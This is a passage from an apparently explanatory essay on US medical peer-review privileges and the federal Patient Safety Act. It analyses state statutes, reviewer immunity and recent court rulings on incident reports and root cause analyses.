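California law required the hospital to report the leave and the restrictions to the state's Medical Board, which licenses doctors, but the hospital reported neither. The Board heard about Dr. A. from a confidential informant and subpoenaed the committee's records. The hospital replied that the peer-review privilege protected the records.

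Within months, and without a lawsuit, the committee had got a confession from Dr. A. and had him treated and closely monitored. But it could protect patients at only one hospital. Dr. A. could have applied for work at another, and only the Board could stop him from practising throughout the state.

### California's statute

California has had a peer-review privilege since 1968, in section 1157 of its Evidence Code. For this privilege, the answers to the five questions from the heater example are as follows.

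1. What information qualifies? The statute covers the "proceedings" and "records" of committees responsible for evaluating and improving care. In the California Supreme Court's *Alexander v. Superior Court*, a 1993 decision, the court held that doctors' applications for staff privileges were protected too. Patients can still get their own medical charts.
2. Who must hold it? The records must belong to an organised committee of the medical staff or to another recognised review body. Committees of local professional societies also count, unless they include more than 10% of the society's members or someone sits on the review of their own conduct. The legislature keeps adding professions, most recently ambulance and other emergency crews from January 2025, as Hooper Lundy's *Expansion of Evidence Code §1157 Effective January 1, 2025* explains.
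3. Which use does it block? It blocks discovery, and nobody who attended a meeting can be forced to testify about it. It does not make the records inadmissible.
4. Whom does it bind? It binds the parties to civil lawsuits. The legislature has specified that its amendments since 1983 do not keep relevant evidence out of criminal cases.
5. What defeats it? There is no exception for a patient who badly needs the records. The statute does exempt statements made at a meeting by someone who is a party to a lawsuit over the matter reviewed there. It also exempts people seeking staff privileges and suits that accuse an insurer of refusing a reasonable settlement in bad faith.

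The court unanimously ruled against Dr. A.'s hospital, holding that "discovery" means the exchange of evidence between parties to a lawsuit and so does not include a regulator's investigative subpoena.

Patients cannot get around the privilege by using a regulator's conclusions drawn from privileged records. Wendy Fox sued two doctors over a colonoscopy in 1992, saying they had continued after she asked them to stop. A state health investigator read the minutes of the hospital's review and wrote in a draft report that Fox's "wishes were not respected". In *Fox v. Kramer* (2000), the California Supreme Court refused to let the investigator testify or the jury see the draft, because the opinion depended on the minutes. The hospital had not waived the privilege by cooperating with an inspection it had no right to refuse. The draft was weak evidence, since the investigator had not interviewed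 the doctors and the state never finished the report, but the court would also have excluded a thorough report that depended on the minutes.

California's privilege does not stop a committee member from testifying voluntarily, so a doctor who criticises a colleague in committee is relying on the other members not to disclose it. In a 1986 case, a hospital tried to exclude a member who was willing to testify, and the California Supreme Court allowed the testimony. The statute prevents anyone from being "required" to testify, partly to spare busy doctors the burden of appearing in court, and a volunteer does not need that protection.

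### How the states differ

Every state except New Jersey has some kind of peer-review privilege, according to Butler Snow's *A Fifty-State Survey of the Medical Peer Review Privilege*, and New Jersey protects similar material through its 2004 Patient Safety Act. The privileges differ so much that a document protected in one state could be available in another.

States differ partly in who can obtain peer-review information. Arizona's statute, as quoted in *State Medical Peer Review* (Scheutzow 1999), expressly lets the licensing boards use it, whereas California's highest court had to infer that permission from the word "discovery". Kentucky's highest court held in 1998 that the state's privilege applied when a doctor sued over a review but not when a patient sued for malpractice. The legislature extended the privilege to malpractice suits twenty years later.

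States also disagree about incident reports, the forms that nurses and other staff fill in when something goes wrong. An Ohio statute makes these reports undiscoverable and inadmissible in injury suits. In *Riverside Hospital v. Johnson* (2006), Virginia's highest court ordered a hospital to produce them because it considered them factual records of ordinary business, not a committee's deliberations. Virginia's approach follows the underlying facts rule more closely. Ohio's is more reassuring to a nurse deciding what to write, but it keeps injured patients from using what may be the only account from the day of the injury.

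North Carolina protects the materials that a committee considers, but not information available from other sources. In March 2026, the state's Court of Appeals applied this rule in *McGehee v. Farber*, a suit over a patient who died of an aortic dissection the day after UNC Medical Center discharged him. His widow wanted to question eight other doctors about his care and about past incidents involving one of the defendants. The court allowed the questions, except where a doctor had learned the answer solely through a review committee. It also ordered the hospital to produce redacted patient complaints and an incident report that the hospital had tried to protect under a federal statute instead of the state privilege.

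Waiver rules also vary. In Texas, the committee can waive the privilege, but only in writing. North Carolina lets committee members testify in a civil suit but forbids questions about what they told the committee or the opinions they formed there, so, unlike in California, a willing witness cannot undo the protection.

The privilege can reduce a hospital's own liability as well as limit what a patient can prove against a doctor. Many states let patients sue a hospital for carelessly letting a bad doctor practise there. The best evidence is usually in the files of the committee that approved the doctor, and the privilege protects those files. Benson and colleagues report that appeals courts in Tennessee and Colorado have read their states' peer-review statutes as barring these claims altogether. A hospital that expects to pay less in damages for keeping a dangerous doctor has less reason to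 review that doctor, as in the earlier model of a broad shield.

### Immunity for the reviewers

The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 protects reviewers from paying damages. It does not make their records privileged, so the minutes of a review meeting may be evidence in a suit even if the reviewer is immune from damages.

Congress acted partly because of a lawsuit by Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, who declined to become a partner in the town's main clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in proceedings to end his privileges at the only hospital in town. He sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled. Congress concluded that the threat of such awards "unreasonably discourages" doctors from taking part in peer review. The Supreme Court later upheld Patrick's right to sue. The case was an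 odd argument for immunity, because it also suggested that competitors could abuse peer review.

The Act tries to deal with both problems. It protects a hospital and its reviewers from damages only if they acted:

1. in the reasonable belief that they were furthering the quality of care;
2. after a reasonable effort to get the facts;
3. after giving the doctor adequate notice and a hearing, or other procedures that were fair in the circumstances;
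4. in the reasonable belief that the facts justified the action.

Courts presume that the reviewers met these standards unless the disciplined doctor proves otherwise. The immunity does not cover civil rights claims or prevent a court from ordering a hospital to reinstate a doctor. Reviewers still have to pay for their defence, though LSU Law Center's *The Federal Peer Review Law* notes that the Act encouraged malpractice insurers to cover peer review.

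Doctors had overcome the immunity in only 17 of 133 challenges (12.8%) by 2011. Benson and colleagues think such strong protection makes it too easy to punish whistleblowers and competitors through "sham" reviews. The low success rate does not show how many reviews were shams, because judges would also reject most challenges if most reviews were fair. Benson and colleagues acknowledge that public accusations are usually one-sided because hospitals seldom comment.

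In return for the immunity, hospitals must report to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal registry, when they restrict a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, or when a doctor gives up privileges while under investigation. Before the registry existed, hospitals often let incompetent doctors leave quietly and find work elsewhere. Licensing boards also report their sanctions to it, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must check the registry when a doctor applies and every two years afterwards. Malpractice plaintiffs can use it only in very limited circumstances.

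The government can take away the immunity of a hospital that persistently fails to report, but Benson and colleagues found that it had never done so.

### Why federal courts refuse the privilege

State privileges apply in federal court when a patient's claim rests on state law, as most malpractice claims do. For claims under federal law, judges decide which privileges to recognise. Federal appeals courts have repeatedly declined to recognise a medical peer-review privilege, citing the Supreme Court's refusal to protect university tenure files.

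Two of the leading cases involved doctors who alleged discrimination. In *Virmani v. Novant Health* (2001), a North Carolina hospital had ended the staff privileges of a doctor of Indian origin, who wanted peer-review records to compare his treatment with that of colleagues. The Fourth Circuit let him have them. It distinguished malpractice suits, where the injury happens before the committee meets and the patient can prove it in other ways. In a discrimination case, the review itself is the alleged wrong, and its records may be the only proof. The Eleventh Circuit followed this reasoning in *Adkins v. Christie* (2007), a suit by a Black doctor in Georgia.

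*Agster v. Maricopa County* (2005) was closer to an ordinary injury case. Charles Agster, who had an intellectual disability, died after officers restrained him in an Arizona jail, and his family asked for the jail health service's review of the death. The Ninth Circuit ordered its release. It noted that Congress had considered peer review in 1986 without creating a privilege, and it thought public access to reviews was especially important when the patient was a prisoner. The family had sued under both state and federal law, and the court applied federal privilege law to all the claims.

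Reviewers thus cannot know when they meet whether the privilege will hold, because that depends partly on who sues and under which law. The gap in protection matters less in malpractice cases, since most patients have no federal claim. It matters more when a doctor suspects bias, and there the federal courts have the better argument, because a privilege that hid the records of a discriminatory review would protect the reviewers from the doctor they had wronged.

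### Pennsylvania narrows it and Florida opens the files

In *Reginelli v. Boggs* (2018), a patient claimed that an emergency doctor at a Pennsylvania hospital had failed to diagnose a heart problem. The doctor and the emergency department's director both worked for the company that staffed the department, and the director kept a file of reviews of the doctor's performance. Pennsylvania's highest court ruled 4 to 3 that the patient could have the file. It held that the staffing company did not qualify as a health care provider under the state's peer-review statute and that one supervisor was not a "review committee". The majority also suggested that the privilege did not cover committees deciding on doctors' credentials.

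The decision upset arrangements that many hospitals had thought safe, because contractors often run their emergency, anaesthesia and radiology departments. The same court retreated in *Leadbitter v. Keystone Anesthesia Consultants* (2021), holding that a credentials committee can qualify if it carries out peer review. Hospitals can adapt to such rulings by moving reviews into a committee that qualifies, which protects the records but does not necessarily improve the reviews.

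Florida's voters went much further in November 2004, when about four-fifths of them approved Amendment 7 to the state constitution. It gives patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident", which includes negligence and any other act or failure that injured a patient or could have. The term expressly covers incidents that a peer-review committee has examined. Patients can also see records about other patients' injuries, with the names removed. Trial lawyers backed the amendment, while doctors backed a limit on lawyers' fees in the same election.

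The legislature tried to let patients see only final reports about conditions similar to their own, and only records made after the vote. In *Florida Hospital Waterman v. Buster* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court rejected these limits and applied the amendment to older records. In 2017 it held that the amendment also covers reports that a hospital's lawyers had commissioned from outside reviewers. Hospitals have since turned to the federal Patient Safety Act for protection, with mixed results.

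The amendment gives patients access to records but does not mention their use at trial. It resembles Blander's proposal to let patients, but not juries, read internal reviews. Such access would not reassure a doctor who fears that a reviewer's comments will lead a patient's lawyer to the right witnesses.

Florida should be the best place to study whether doctors stop criticising one another when they lose the privilege. The change was sudden, voters imposed it on every hospital in the state, and hospitals already had to report serious incidents to a state agency. A researcher could compare those reports before and after 2004 with reports from states that kept their privileges, but no such study seems to have been published. As with aviation reports, a fall in the number of reports could mean fewer incidents or less reporting.

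### Do doctors discipline colleagues more when the law protects them?

The case for protection starts from a plausible account of how doctors behave. *Rethinking Peer Review* (Ilene Moore and colleagues, 2006) identifies three assumptions behind this case: that only doctors can judge other doctors' work, that confidentiality makes them candid, and that they act in good faith. *Save Thousands of Lives Every Year* (Williams, 2016) argues for strengthening the privilege. When Congress debated the 1986 Act, a member of the House said that nearly every witness had called the threat of litigation a major barrier to peer review.

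That testimony came largely from people who stood to gain from immunity, and it concerned suits by disciplined doctors. It is little evidence of whether reviewers also needed protection from patients' lawyers. Reviewers have other worries that the law can't do much about. Scheutzow notes that a doctor who criticises a colleague may lose referrals, and neither a privilege nor an immunity prevents that.

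Legal protection has not been enough to produce the amount of discipline officials expected. Before the Data Bank opened in 1990, they expected hospitals to report between 5,000 and 10,000 actions a year, but hospitals reported an average of 650 a year up to 2007, at most 13% of the number expected. By the end of 2007, 2,845 of the 5,823 registered hospitals (49%) had never reported an action. In South Dakota the share was three-quarters, according to The Health Care Blog's *Is Hospital Peer Review a Sham* (2009).

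The forecast may have been too high, and a small hospital can go many years without a reportable case. But hospitals also avoid reporting. A federally funded study in 1994 surveyed 144 rural hospitals in the Pacific Northwest and found that about a fifth had increased their use of measures that keep a case out of the Data Bank. These included extra training, monitoring, and suspensions short enough to avoid the 30-day rule. Most of this was legal, and some of it may have been good for patients, since a doctor who needs more training is better off getting it than losing the right to practise. But the doctor's next hospital would not learn about the problem.

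Scheutzow made the most direct test of the state laws. She classified the 50 states and the District of Columbia by how strongly they protected peer review, and researchers at the University of Washington compared these classes with hospitals' reports to the Data Bank. Stronger protection did not lead to more reports, although it should have if it encouraged doctors to act against colleagues. The only measure that affected reporting, as Benson and colleagues quote the result, was "a strong penalty for failing to report peer review actions".

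This is useful evidence against the claim that privileges greatly increase discipline, but the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. The 650 reports a year average about 13 for each of the 51 jurisdictions. Nearly every state already had some privilege, and the federal immunity applied everywhere, so the study compared more protection with less and could not show what happens with none. States with weak discipline might also have responded by passing stronger laws, which would hide any benefit.

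Reports are also an imperfect measure of peer review. Scheutzow concedes that the best committees may catch problems early and never need to restrict anyone. Because discipline was so rare compared with other signs of incompetence, she assumes that more review would produce more reports. The finding about penalties is also ambiguous, since fines may lead hospitals to discipline more doctors or only to report discipline they were already imposing.

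A privilege might make doctors franker when they review one another's care, but their opinions might still be unreliable. Scheutzow cites a 1992 review of research on such assessments, which found only 17 studies in 24 years and concluded that doctors agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance.

### What hospitals learn from being sued

The argument also depends on whether lawsuits and safety work conflict. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) surveyed more than 400 people who worked in risk management, claims and quality improvement, and interviewed 35 people responsible for safety in hospitals around the country. In a summary for UCLA, she reports that over 95% of the hospitals in the study used information from lawsuits in their safety work.

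Lawsuits can reveal errors that staff never reported. The exchange of evidence can also uncover details that an internal review missed, and a run of claims can point to a dangerous procedure or department. A privilege that discouraged patients from suing would cut off some of this information. Schwartz (2013) adds in the *New York Times* that studies have not found that medical staff underreport errors because they fear litigation.

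The survey does not show that hospitals would be equally open without a privilege, because all of them were already protected by confidentiality laws. Schwartz attributes hospitals' greater willingness to discuss mistakes partly to those laws and to laws that require hospitals to tell patients about errors. The respondents were also describing their own work, and it is easier to say that lawsuit data is useful than to show that it prevented injuries. Schwartz concedes that too few patients sue for claims to give an accurate picture of a hospital's failings, and that the size of a payment may not reflect the merits of the case. Hospitals told her that they allowed for these limitations.

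Benson and colleagues want to abolish all federal and state protections for peer review and make it public. Their main example is Redding Medical Center in California where, by their account, two heart specialists performed a very large number of unnecessary operations between 1992 and 2002 and worked with administrators to block peer review, although other doctors had raised concerns. Secrecy may have made it harder for outsiders to notice that nobody was reviewing the operations. But publishing the committee's minutes would not have helped if the committee never met. A duty to review such cases, with an outside check that the review took place, would address that failure more directly.

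They also support fines for each failure to report to the Data Bank, and fines fit Scheutzow's finding better than abolishing the privilege does. A legislature could impose the fines and still keep the privilege against patients' lawyers. To enforce them, inspectors would have to compare what hospitals report with what their committees decide. In 2002 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tried this comparison for the federal agency that runs the Data Bank. It offered hospitals and health plans amnesty for any violations it found, but they refused to open their peer-review records, and the firm abandoned the study.

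## The Patient Safety Act and the fight over what it covers

Peer-review privileges vary from state to state, so hospitals could not rely on them when sharing lessons from their mistakes with other hospitals. Congress tried to fix this with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act creates a federal privilege for safety information that hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and other providers prepare for a patient safety organization (PSO). A PSO analyses this information and has no power to punish anyone. Participation is voluntary.

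### Why Congress acted

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health policy, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. According to Justice Scott's opinion in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a Kentucky case, the report attributed most errors to faulty systems and processes, not to reckless individuals.

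Lawsuits and peer review are poorly suited to finding faulty systems. A malpractice suit requires an injured patient and covers one case, while a peer-review committee usually judges one doctor. The main accreditation body required hospitals to analyse serious events, but no comparable system covered near misses. Some hazards are also too rare for a single hospital to recognise. If an infusion pump fails once a year in each of 50 hospitals, only someone who sees all 50 reports is likely to suspect the pump.

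The Institute recommended extending peer-review protection to data that providers share to improve safety. It also warned that a reporting system can hold providers accountable or help them learn, but that doing both is difficult in practice. Congress tried to separate the two aims by protecting new safety analysis and leaving the rules for existing records unchanged. Senator Enzi, who chaired the committee responsible for the bill, said that information then available to plaintiffs' lawyers would "remain available just as it is today".

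The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decides which organisations to list as patient safety organisations (PSOs). A PSO must make patient safety its main activity, employ qualified staff and sign contracts with more than one provider within two years. It must renew its certification every three years, and it cannot be a health insurer or part of one. The University of Kentucky's hospital used a PSO run by an alliance of 116 academic medical centres and 260 affiliated hospitals. Hospitals choose their PSO and sign a contract with it, so a PSO is less independent of the hospitals that report to it than NASA is of pilots.

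### The records of one fall

In May 2022 Marietta Jones entered Baptist Health Paducah, a Kentucky hospital, with symptoms of liver disease. She fell while walking to the bathroom with a caregiver, and the next day staff discovered she had broken her hip. Her illness had altered her mental state, so she could not remember the fall. She sued, and the dispute over the hospital's records reached the Kentucky Supreme Court as *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (Bisig, 2025).

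A fall like this can produce five kinds of record.

1. Staff write in the patient's chart. The chart is never privileged under the Act. In Jones's case it was little help, because the trial judge found that it did not describe where or how she fell.
2. A nurse completes an incident report. Kentucky requires hospitals to have effective procedures for tracking incidents, and Baptist's policy on falls required a report before the end of the shift. The hospital produced an eight-page report that day. This report is not privileged either, even if the hospital also sends it to a PSO.
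3. The hospital enters information into its patient safety evaluation system, the process by which it collects and analyses information for a PSO. Under HHS's rules, information that the hospital documents as collected there for reporting is privileged immediately, so the hospital need not rush to send it. A copy of the incident report can be privileged too, as long as the hospital keeps the original elsewhere.
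4. Staff conduct a root cause analysis, a structured inquiry into why the event happened and how to prevent another. Baptist's ran to 40 pages and included suggestions for changing its procedures. It was privileged because the hospital prepared it for a PSO, reported it to one and did not need it to meet another legal duty.
5. The PSO receives the analysis, compares it with reports from other providers and sends back advice. The submission stays privileged, and so does the analysis that the PSO develops.

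If a hospital has not yet reported a document to the PSO, it can remove the document from the evaluation system, record the date of removal and use the document to satisfy a state regulator. The document then loses its federal protection. HHS intended this "drop out" procedure for hospitals that are unsure what a regulator will require.

The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the rule that implements the Act, lets a hospital send information that identifies a patient to a PSO without the patient's authorisation.

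### The definition

The Act's protected category is "patient safety work product". Section 299b-21 of title 42 of the U.S. Code defines it as "any data, reports, records, memoranda, analyses" or written or oral statements that qualify by one of three routes:

1. A provider assembles or develops the information for reporting to a PSO and does report it, and the information could improve patient safety or the quality or outcomes of care.
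2. A PSO develops the information for its own safety activities, and it could lead to the same improvements.
3. The information would "identify or constitute the deliberations or analysis of" a patient safety evaluation system, or would reveal that someone had made a report through one.

Unlike the reporting route, the deliberations route doesn't require the provider to send the information to a patient safety organization, so it can cover a discussion that never leaves the hospital.

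Two exclusions limit all three routes. The definition leaves out medical records, billing and discharge information, and "any other original patient or provider record". It also leaves out information that a provider collects, maintains or develops separately from its evaluation system, or that exists separately from it. Sending a copy of this separate information to a PSO does not make it privileged.

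Most of the litigation arises because the routes to protection conflict with the exclusions. Baptist could argue that a nurse wrote the incident report for a PSO, while Jones could argue that it was an original provider record. The section does not define "original provider record" or provide a rule for documents that a hospital created for two reasons.

The Act also does not require a hospital to adopt any recommendation in its root cause analysis to keep the privilege, a condition that mattered in the heater example. A hospital could conclude that one caregiver was too few for a confused patient, leave staffing unchanged and still withhold the analysis from the next patient who fell.

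### Whom the privilege binds

Section 299b-22 of title 42 of the U.S. Code makes patient safety work product privileged and confidential. The privilege blocks subpoenas, discovery and use as evidence in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings, whether federal, state or local. It also prevents release under FOIA and similar state laws, and it applies in disciplinary proceedings against a provider.

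The Act's privilege is therefore much broader than California's peer-review privilege, which did not stop the state's Medical Board from obtaining records about Dr. A. In 2012 an Illinois appeals court let Walgreens withhold reports of medication errors by three of its pharmacists from the state agency that regulates them. Walgreens had sent the reports to a PSO and swore that it kept no others. Scott points out that the Illinois opinion mentioned no state duty to create such reports, so the result might have been different for a hospital.

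The privilege has only a few exceptions, and none is based on a patient's need for the evidence. A court can allow work product in a criminal proceeding if a judge first inspects it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. Work product can also be disclosed if every provider it identifies agrees. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting in good faith can use work product in a suit for reinstatement, back pay or similar relief. Anyone may voluntarily disclose material that identifies no provider, patient or reporter.

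Other exceptions lift only the duty of confidentiality. For example, providers may share work product for safety activities and approved research, or with the Food and Drug Administration, their accrediting body or, if they reasonably believe it necessary, the police. The work product remains privileged in the recipient's hands. A document used in a criminal trial is no longer confidential but is still privileged, so an injured patient may be able to read it but cannot use it in a civil case.

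The statute set a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable work product without permission. A nurse who gave a reporter a privileged analysis because the hospital had ignored it could therefore be fined. Within HHS, the Office for Civil Rights handles enforcement, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists the PSOs.

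The Act overrides federal, state and local laws that would require providers to disclose work product, but leaves in place any law that protects safety information more strongly. It also preserves state laws that require providers to report information that is not work product. A state therefore cannot order a hospital to hand over a privileged analysis, but it can require the hospital to keep an incident report, which then falls outside the privilege.

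### Kentucky and the records that states require

Luvetta Goff died during elective spine surgery at the University of Kentucky's hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse reported the event the same day through the hospital's electronic safety system, which automatically sent incident reports to the patient safety organization (PSO) every 45 days. The hospital kept no separate incident report, although Kentucky's regulations required hospitals to maintain such reports. When Goff's estate asked for the report, her surgeons claimed the federal privilege.

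A lower appeals court limited the privilege to documents containing "self-examining analysis", much as courts had done with the self-critical analysis privilege. Scott rejected that limit because it came from commentary on a 2003 bill that Congress never passed. The Act also protects data and reports that feed into an analysis. But Scott concluded that information that normally goes in an incident report required by the state did not become privileged just because the hospital had stored it only in its safety system. A judge could inspect the nurse's report privately and separate the required information from anything privileged.

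Two dissenting justices agreed that Goff's family was entitled to an incident report. They objected to letting a judge take it from the protected system, which they thought would discourage hospitals from participating. In their view, the family should instead demand that the hospital write the report that state law required. That would protect the system, but a report written years after a death may omit what the nurse remembered that day.

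Only two of the other five justices who heard the case joined Scott's opinion in full, so its reasoning was not binding. The court settled on a compromise two years later in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (Keller, 2016), which arose from the death of Eva Louise Nall following laparoscopic surgery. If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting and recordkeeping duties, a judge has no reason to look inside its evaluation system. Otherwise, the judge can inspect the system and release the information that the required reports would usually contain.

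*Clouse* gives hospitals a good reason to keep proper records outside the protected system, since doing so keeps judges from examining what is inside it. It also responds to the dissent in *Tibbs*, which did not explain how a patient could force a hospital to write a missing report.

In *Kitchen*, decided in December 2025, the court applied these principles to Jones's fall. The hospital argued that Kentucky's tracking rule did not cover falls because it mentions only transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors. The court read these as examples and held that the hospital had created the incident report to comply with the rule, so the federal privilege did not apply. The state peer-review privilege did not apply either, because the report described the event on the day it happened and did not evaluate anyone's competence.

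The trial judge had ordered the hospital to release the facts in the root cause analysis, because Jones's medical record did not describe the fall and she needed that information for her lawsuit. The Kentucky Supreme Court held that the privilege covered the whole document. It found nothing in the Act that lets a judge extract facts from patient safety work product, even for a patient who needs them.

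This is stricter than the usual treatment of a document that mixes facts and opinions. The underlying facts rule still applies, but only to sources outside the document. Jones can question the caregiver, send the hospital written questions and read the incident report. She can learn what staff saw, but not what the hospital decided had gone wrong. If the root cause analysis recorded something that witnesses later forgot, she may never find it.

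The court's reading follows the text, and it would be harder to defend if the incident report were privileged too. A continuing-education outline from the Kentucky Bar Association calls the other half of the decision, the exception for mandatory records, "questionable".

### HHS's guidance and the disappearing original

While *Clouse* was pending, HHS addressed mandatory records in its 2016 guidance, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005*. The agency said that hospitals cannot use privileged information to meet an outside legal duty, and that information prepared for a health regulator is not privileged. The guidance affected hospitals in much of the country, because 26 states and the District of Columbia had systems for reporting adverse events by November 2014.

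HHS was worried about two tactics. Some providers seemed to be keeping mandatory records only in their evaluation systems, claiming that this both satisfied the regulator and made the records privileged. Others seemed to be placing copies in the system, destroying the originals and then refusing to release the copies. HHS responded by treating a required record as an unprivileged "original provider record" wherever the provider keeps it. A copy inside the system also loses its protection if the provider must still keep the record and no longer has one outside the system.

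HHS admitted that this changed its earlier view, under which a copy remained protected even after the original disappeared. The new view is better because the old one would have let a hospital destroy an unprivileged document and keep the information for its own use.

The guidance advises hospitals to maintain at least two systems, one for privileged material and another for required records. Under the guidance, a document's purpose can also determine whether it is privileged. A list of the staff on duty is not privileged if it was made to check staffing levels, but it could be if the hospital compiled it after an error so that a PSO could study staffing. Witness statements prepared for the hospital's lawyers or claims staff are not privileged under the Act, but statements collected for a PSO could be. In either case, the witnesses can testify about what they saw.

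This approach works best when a regulation prescribes a particular form. If a rule requires only "effective procedures", a hospital may not know which documents count until a court decides. HHS acknowledged the problem and urged hospitals to ask their regulators in advance what they need.

### Florida's right of access

Amendment 7 to Florida's constitution gives patients access to records of adverse incidents. Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury that her family attributed to negligence at Southern Baptist Hospital. Her brother asked for records of her care and of incidents involving other patients. The hospital produced the reports it had filed with the state and two internal reports about Charles, but withheld other "occurrence reports" kept in its evaluation system.

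A lower appeals court sided with the hospital. It reasoned that the federal privilege covers a document that a hospital keeps only in its system for reporting to a PSO, and that the privilege overrode Amendment 7. The parties then settled, and the day before argument in the Florida Supreme Court they asked to end the case. The court refused because the lower court's ruling would have bound trial judges throughout the state.

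In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.* (Pariente, 2017), the court held that the reports were not work product. Florida's statutes and regulations required hospitals to create and keep incident reports, and Amendment 7 entitled patients to see them. Because the reports fell outside the federal definition, federal and state law did not conflict. The court added that a hospital could not cancel a constitutional right by voluntarily joining a federal programme, and that the lower court's rule would have let hospitals decide which records patients could see by choosing where to file them.

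The duty to keep incident reports is a sound reason for this result and matches the reasoning in Kentucky. The right of access is a weaker reason. Congress made work product privileged regardless of state law, which would mean little if a state could remove a document from the definition by giving patients a right to read it. *Charles* is therefore more convincing for reports that Florida required hospitals to keep than for a voluntary root cause analysis.

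### Does the Act require a "sole purpose"?

The plaintiffs in *Clouse* and *Charles* had both won trial-court rulings that the privilege protects only documents created solely for a PSO. That test is easy to state and stops hospitals from relabelling ordinary paperwork as privileged. But hospitals also use safety reviews to retrain staff, change procedures and manage risk, so the test would penalise them for acting on what they had learned.

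The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the test in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc.* (Brasher, 2024). Tara Loux, a doctor whom BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors, sued for employment discrimination and sought the hospital's files on doctors who had also made errors but kept their jobs. BayCare withheld its "quality files", which contained analyses of safety complaints, and the logs that tracked them. The trial judge ordered their release because BayCare also used the information for peer review and internal safety work, and because the judge thought Florida law required the records.

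The Eleventh Circuit found no "sole purpose" requirement in the Act. BayCare relied on the deliberations route, so it had to show that the files reflected the analysis of its evaluation system and that it did not keep them separately from that system. It could also use the files for other purposes without losing the privilege. HHS's commentary on its 2008 rule allowed providers to use work product internally for any purpose, including discipline. The trial judge's test seemed to come from a chart in the 2016 guidance, which gave examples of information that could qualify if a provider prepared it "solely" for a PSO. The appeals court said that the guidance was not law and that the chart contradicted the rule.

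As *Clouse* encourages, BayCare had also reported serious events through Florida's portal and kept those reports outside its evaluation system. The court distinguished *Charles* because Loux claimed no right under state law to see the files.

*BayCare* is more compatible with Kentucky's cases than the dispute over "sole purpose" might suggest. Kentucky's courts deny protection to a record that another law requires, while *BayCare* allows protection for a record that a hospital chooses to use in several ways. A hospital can satisfy both by writing the required report separately, and it can then use its privileged analysis however it likes.

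The appeals court told the trial judge to reconsider but did not itself declare any particular file privileged. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024) reported that the judge read the files privately and ruled in July 2024 that BayCare could withhold them.

For plaintiffs like Loux, the Act leads to the opposite result from *Virmani* and *Adkins*, in which federal courts gave doctors who alleged discrimination access to peer-review records. Those courts were deciding whether to create a privilege, whereas the Eleventh Circuit had to apply one that Congress had written. The court noted that Loux could still question the people who made the decisions, and that BayCare might waive the privilege if it cited the files in its own defence. But comparing discipline across many doctors is difficult without the files, and an employer accused of bias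 has a reason to keep them private.

### Analysis that never reaches a PSO

Hospitals won again in 2025, when the Pennsylvania Superior Court, the state's intermediate appeals court, decided *Boyle v. Main Line Health*. The hospital in this malpractice suit claimed a state privilege for one safety report and the federal privilege for two others. It lost the state claim because it had not given the report to its patient safety committee or governing board (Tort Talk, 2026). The federal claim succeeded because the hospital had created the other two reports within its evaluation system.

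According to Wilson Elser's *Pennsylvania Appellate Court Latest to Acknowledge PSQIA Privilege*, the court described those documents as made "solely" in accordance with the evaluation system and reported to a PSO. The court also noted that deliberations and analysis need not reach a PSO to be privileged, a point that Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Superior Court Affirms PSQIA Privilege, Limits MCARE Protection in Boyle Decision* emphasises. This mattered less in *Boyle* than it may elsewhere, since the hospital had reported the documents. A separate 2026 Pennsylvania Superior Court opinion notes that Bryn Mawr Hospital has since relied on the privilege for deliberations and analysis while conceding that its documents did not meet the reporting requirements.

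The deliberations route has a sensible purpose, because staff need to discuss an event before they know whether it is worth reporting, and they would speak less freely if protection depended on what they decided. But if the route is read broadly, a hospital can keep its analysis to itself and still claim a privilege that Congress created to encourage sharing. The one limit that remains under *BayCare* is that the analysis must concern information the hospital collects or manages for reporting to a PSO.

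### When the hospital cannot prove its claim

A New York hospital lost a privilege dispute in April 2026 because it had not shown what happened to its reports. In *Adams v. Bassett Healthcare Network* (Corcoran, 2026), a nursing assistant in a secure psychiatric unit alleged that the hospital had fired him for raising safety concerns. He asked for a report he had written in June 2022 and one that a security employee wrote in July, after the incident that led to his dismissal. The hospital claimed both the state and federal privileges.

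A hospital vice president described the reporting system in general terms but did not mention these two reports. The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, ordered their release because nothing showed that a PSO had received and reviewed them. The standard confidentiality notice on every form did not establish the state privilege either. Staff used the system for everything from near misses to employee injuries, so a report's presence in it proved little.

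The result is fair on that evidence, but some of the reasoning is questionable. The reporting route requires a provider to report information to a PSO but does not require proof that the PSO reviewed it. The court also called it "doubtful" that the Act applies to a claim under state law, although the statute expressly covers state civil proceedings. The court left that question open and did not analyse the deliberations route. In *The New York Appellate Division's First PSQIA Decision Denies Privilege Protection* (2026), Wilson Elser expects many more appeals as hospitals continue to join PSOs.

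A month earlier, in *McGehee v. Farber*, the North Carolina Court of Appeals had also rejected a hospital's claim that the federal privilege protected an incident report. Incident reports have thus been the hardest documents for hospitals to protect in Kentucky, Florida, New York and North Carolina, though not always for the same reason.

These cases make the privilege less valuable to the person who first reports an event. A nurse filling in a form after a patient falls cannot know whether a court will later find that a state regulation required the form, or whether an administrator will produce an adequate affidavit. The people who conduct a root cause analysis have much firmer protection. This division may be reasonable if nurses will record events anyway because their employer requires it, and if candid analysis is easier to avoid.

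### Participation and the harm hospitals miss

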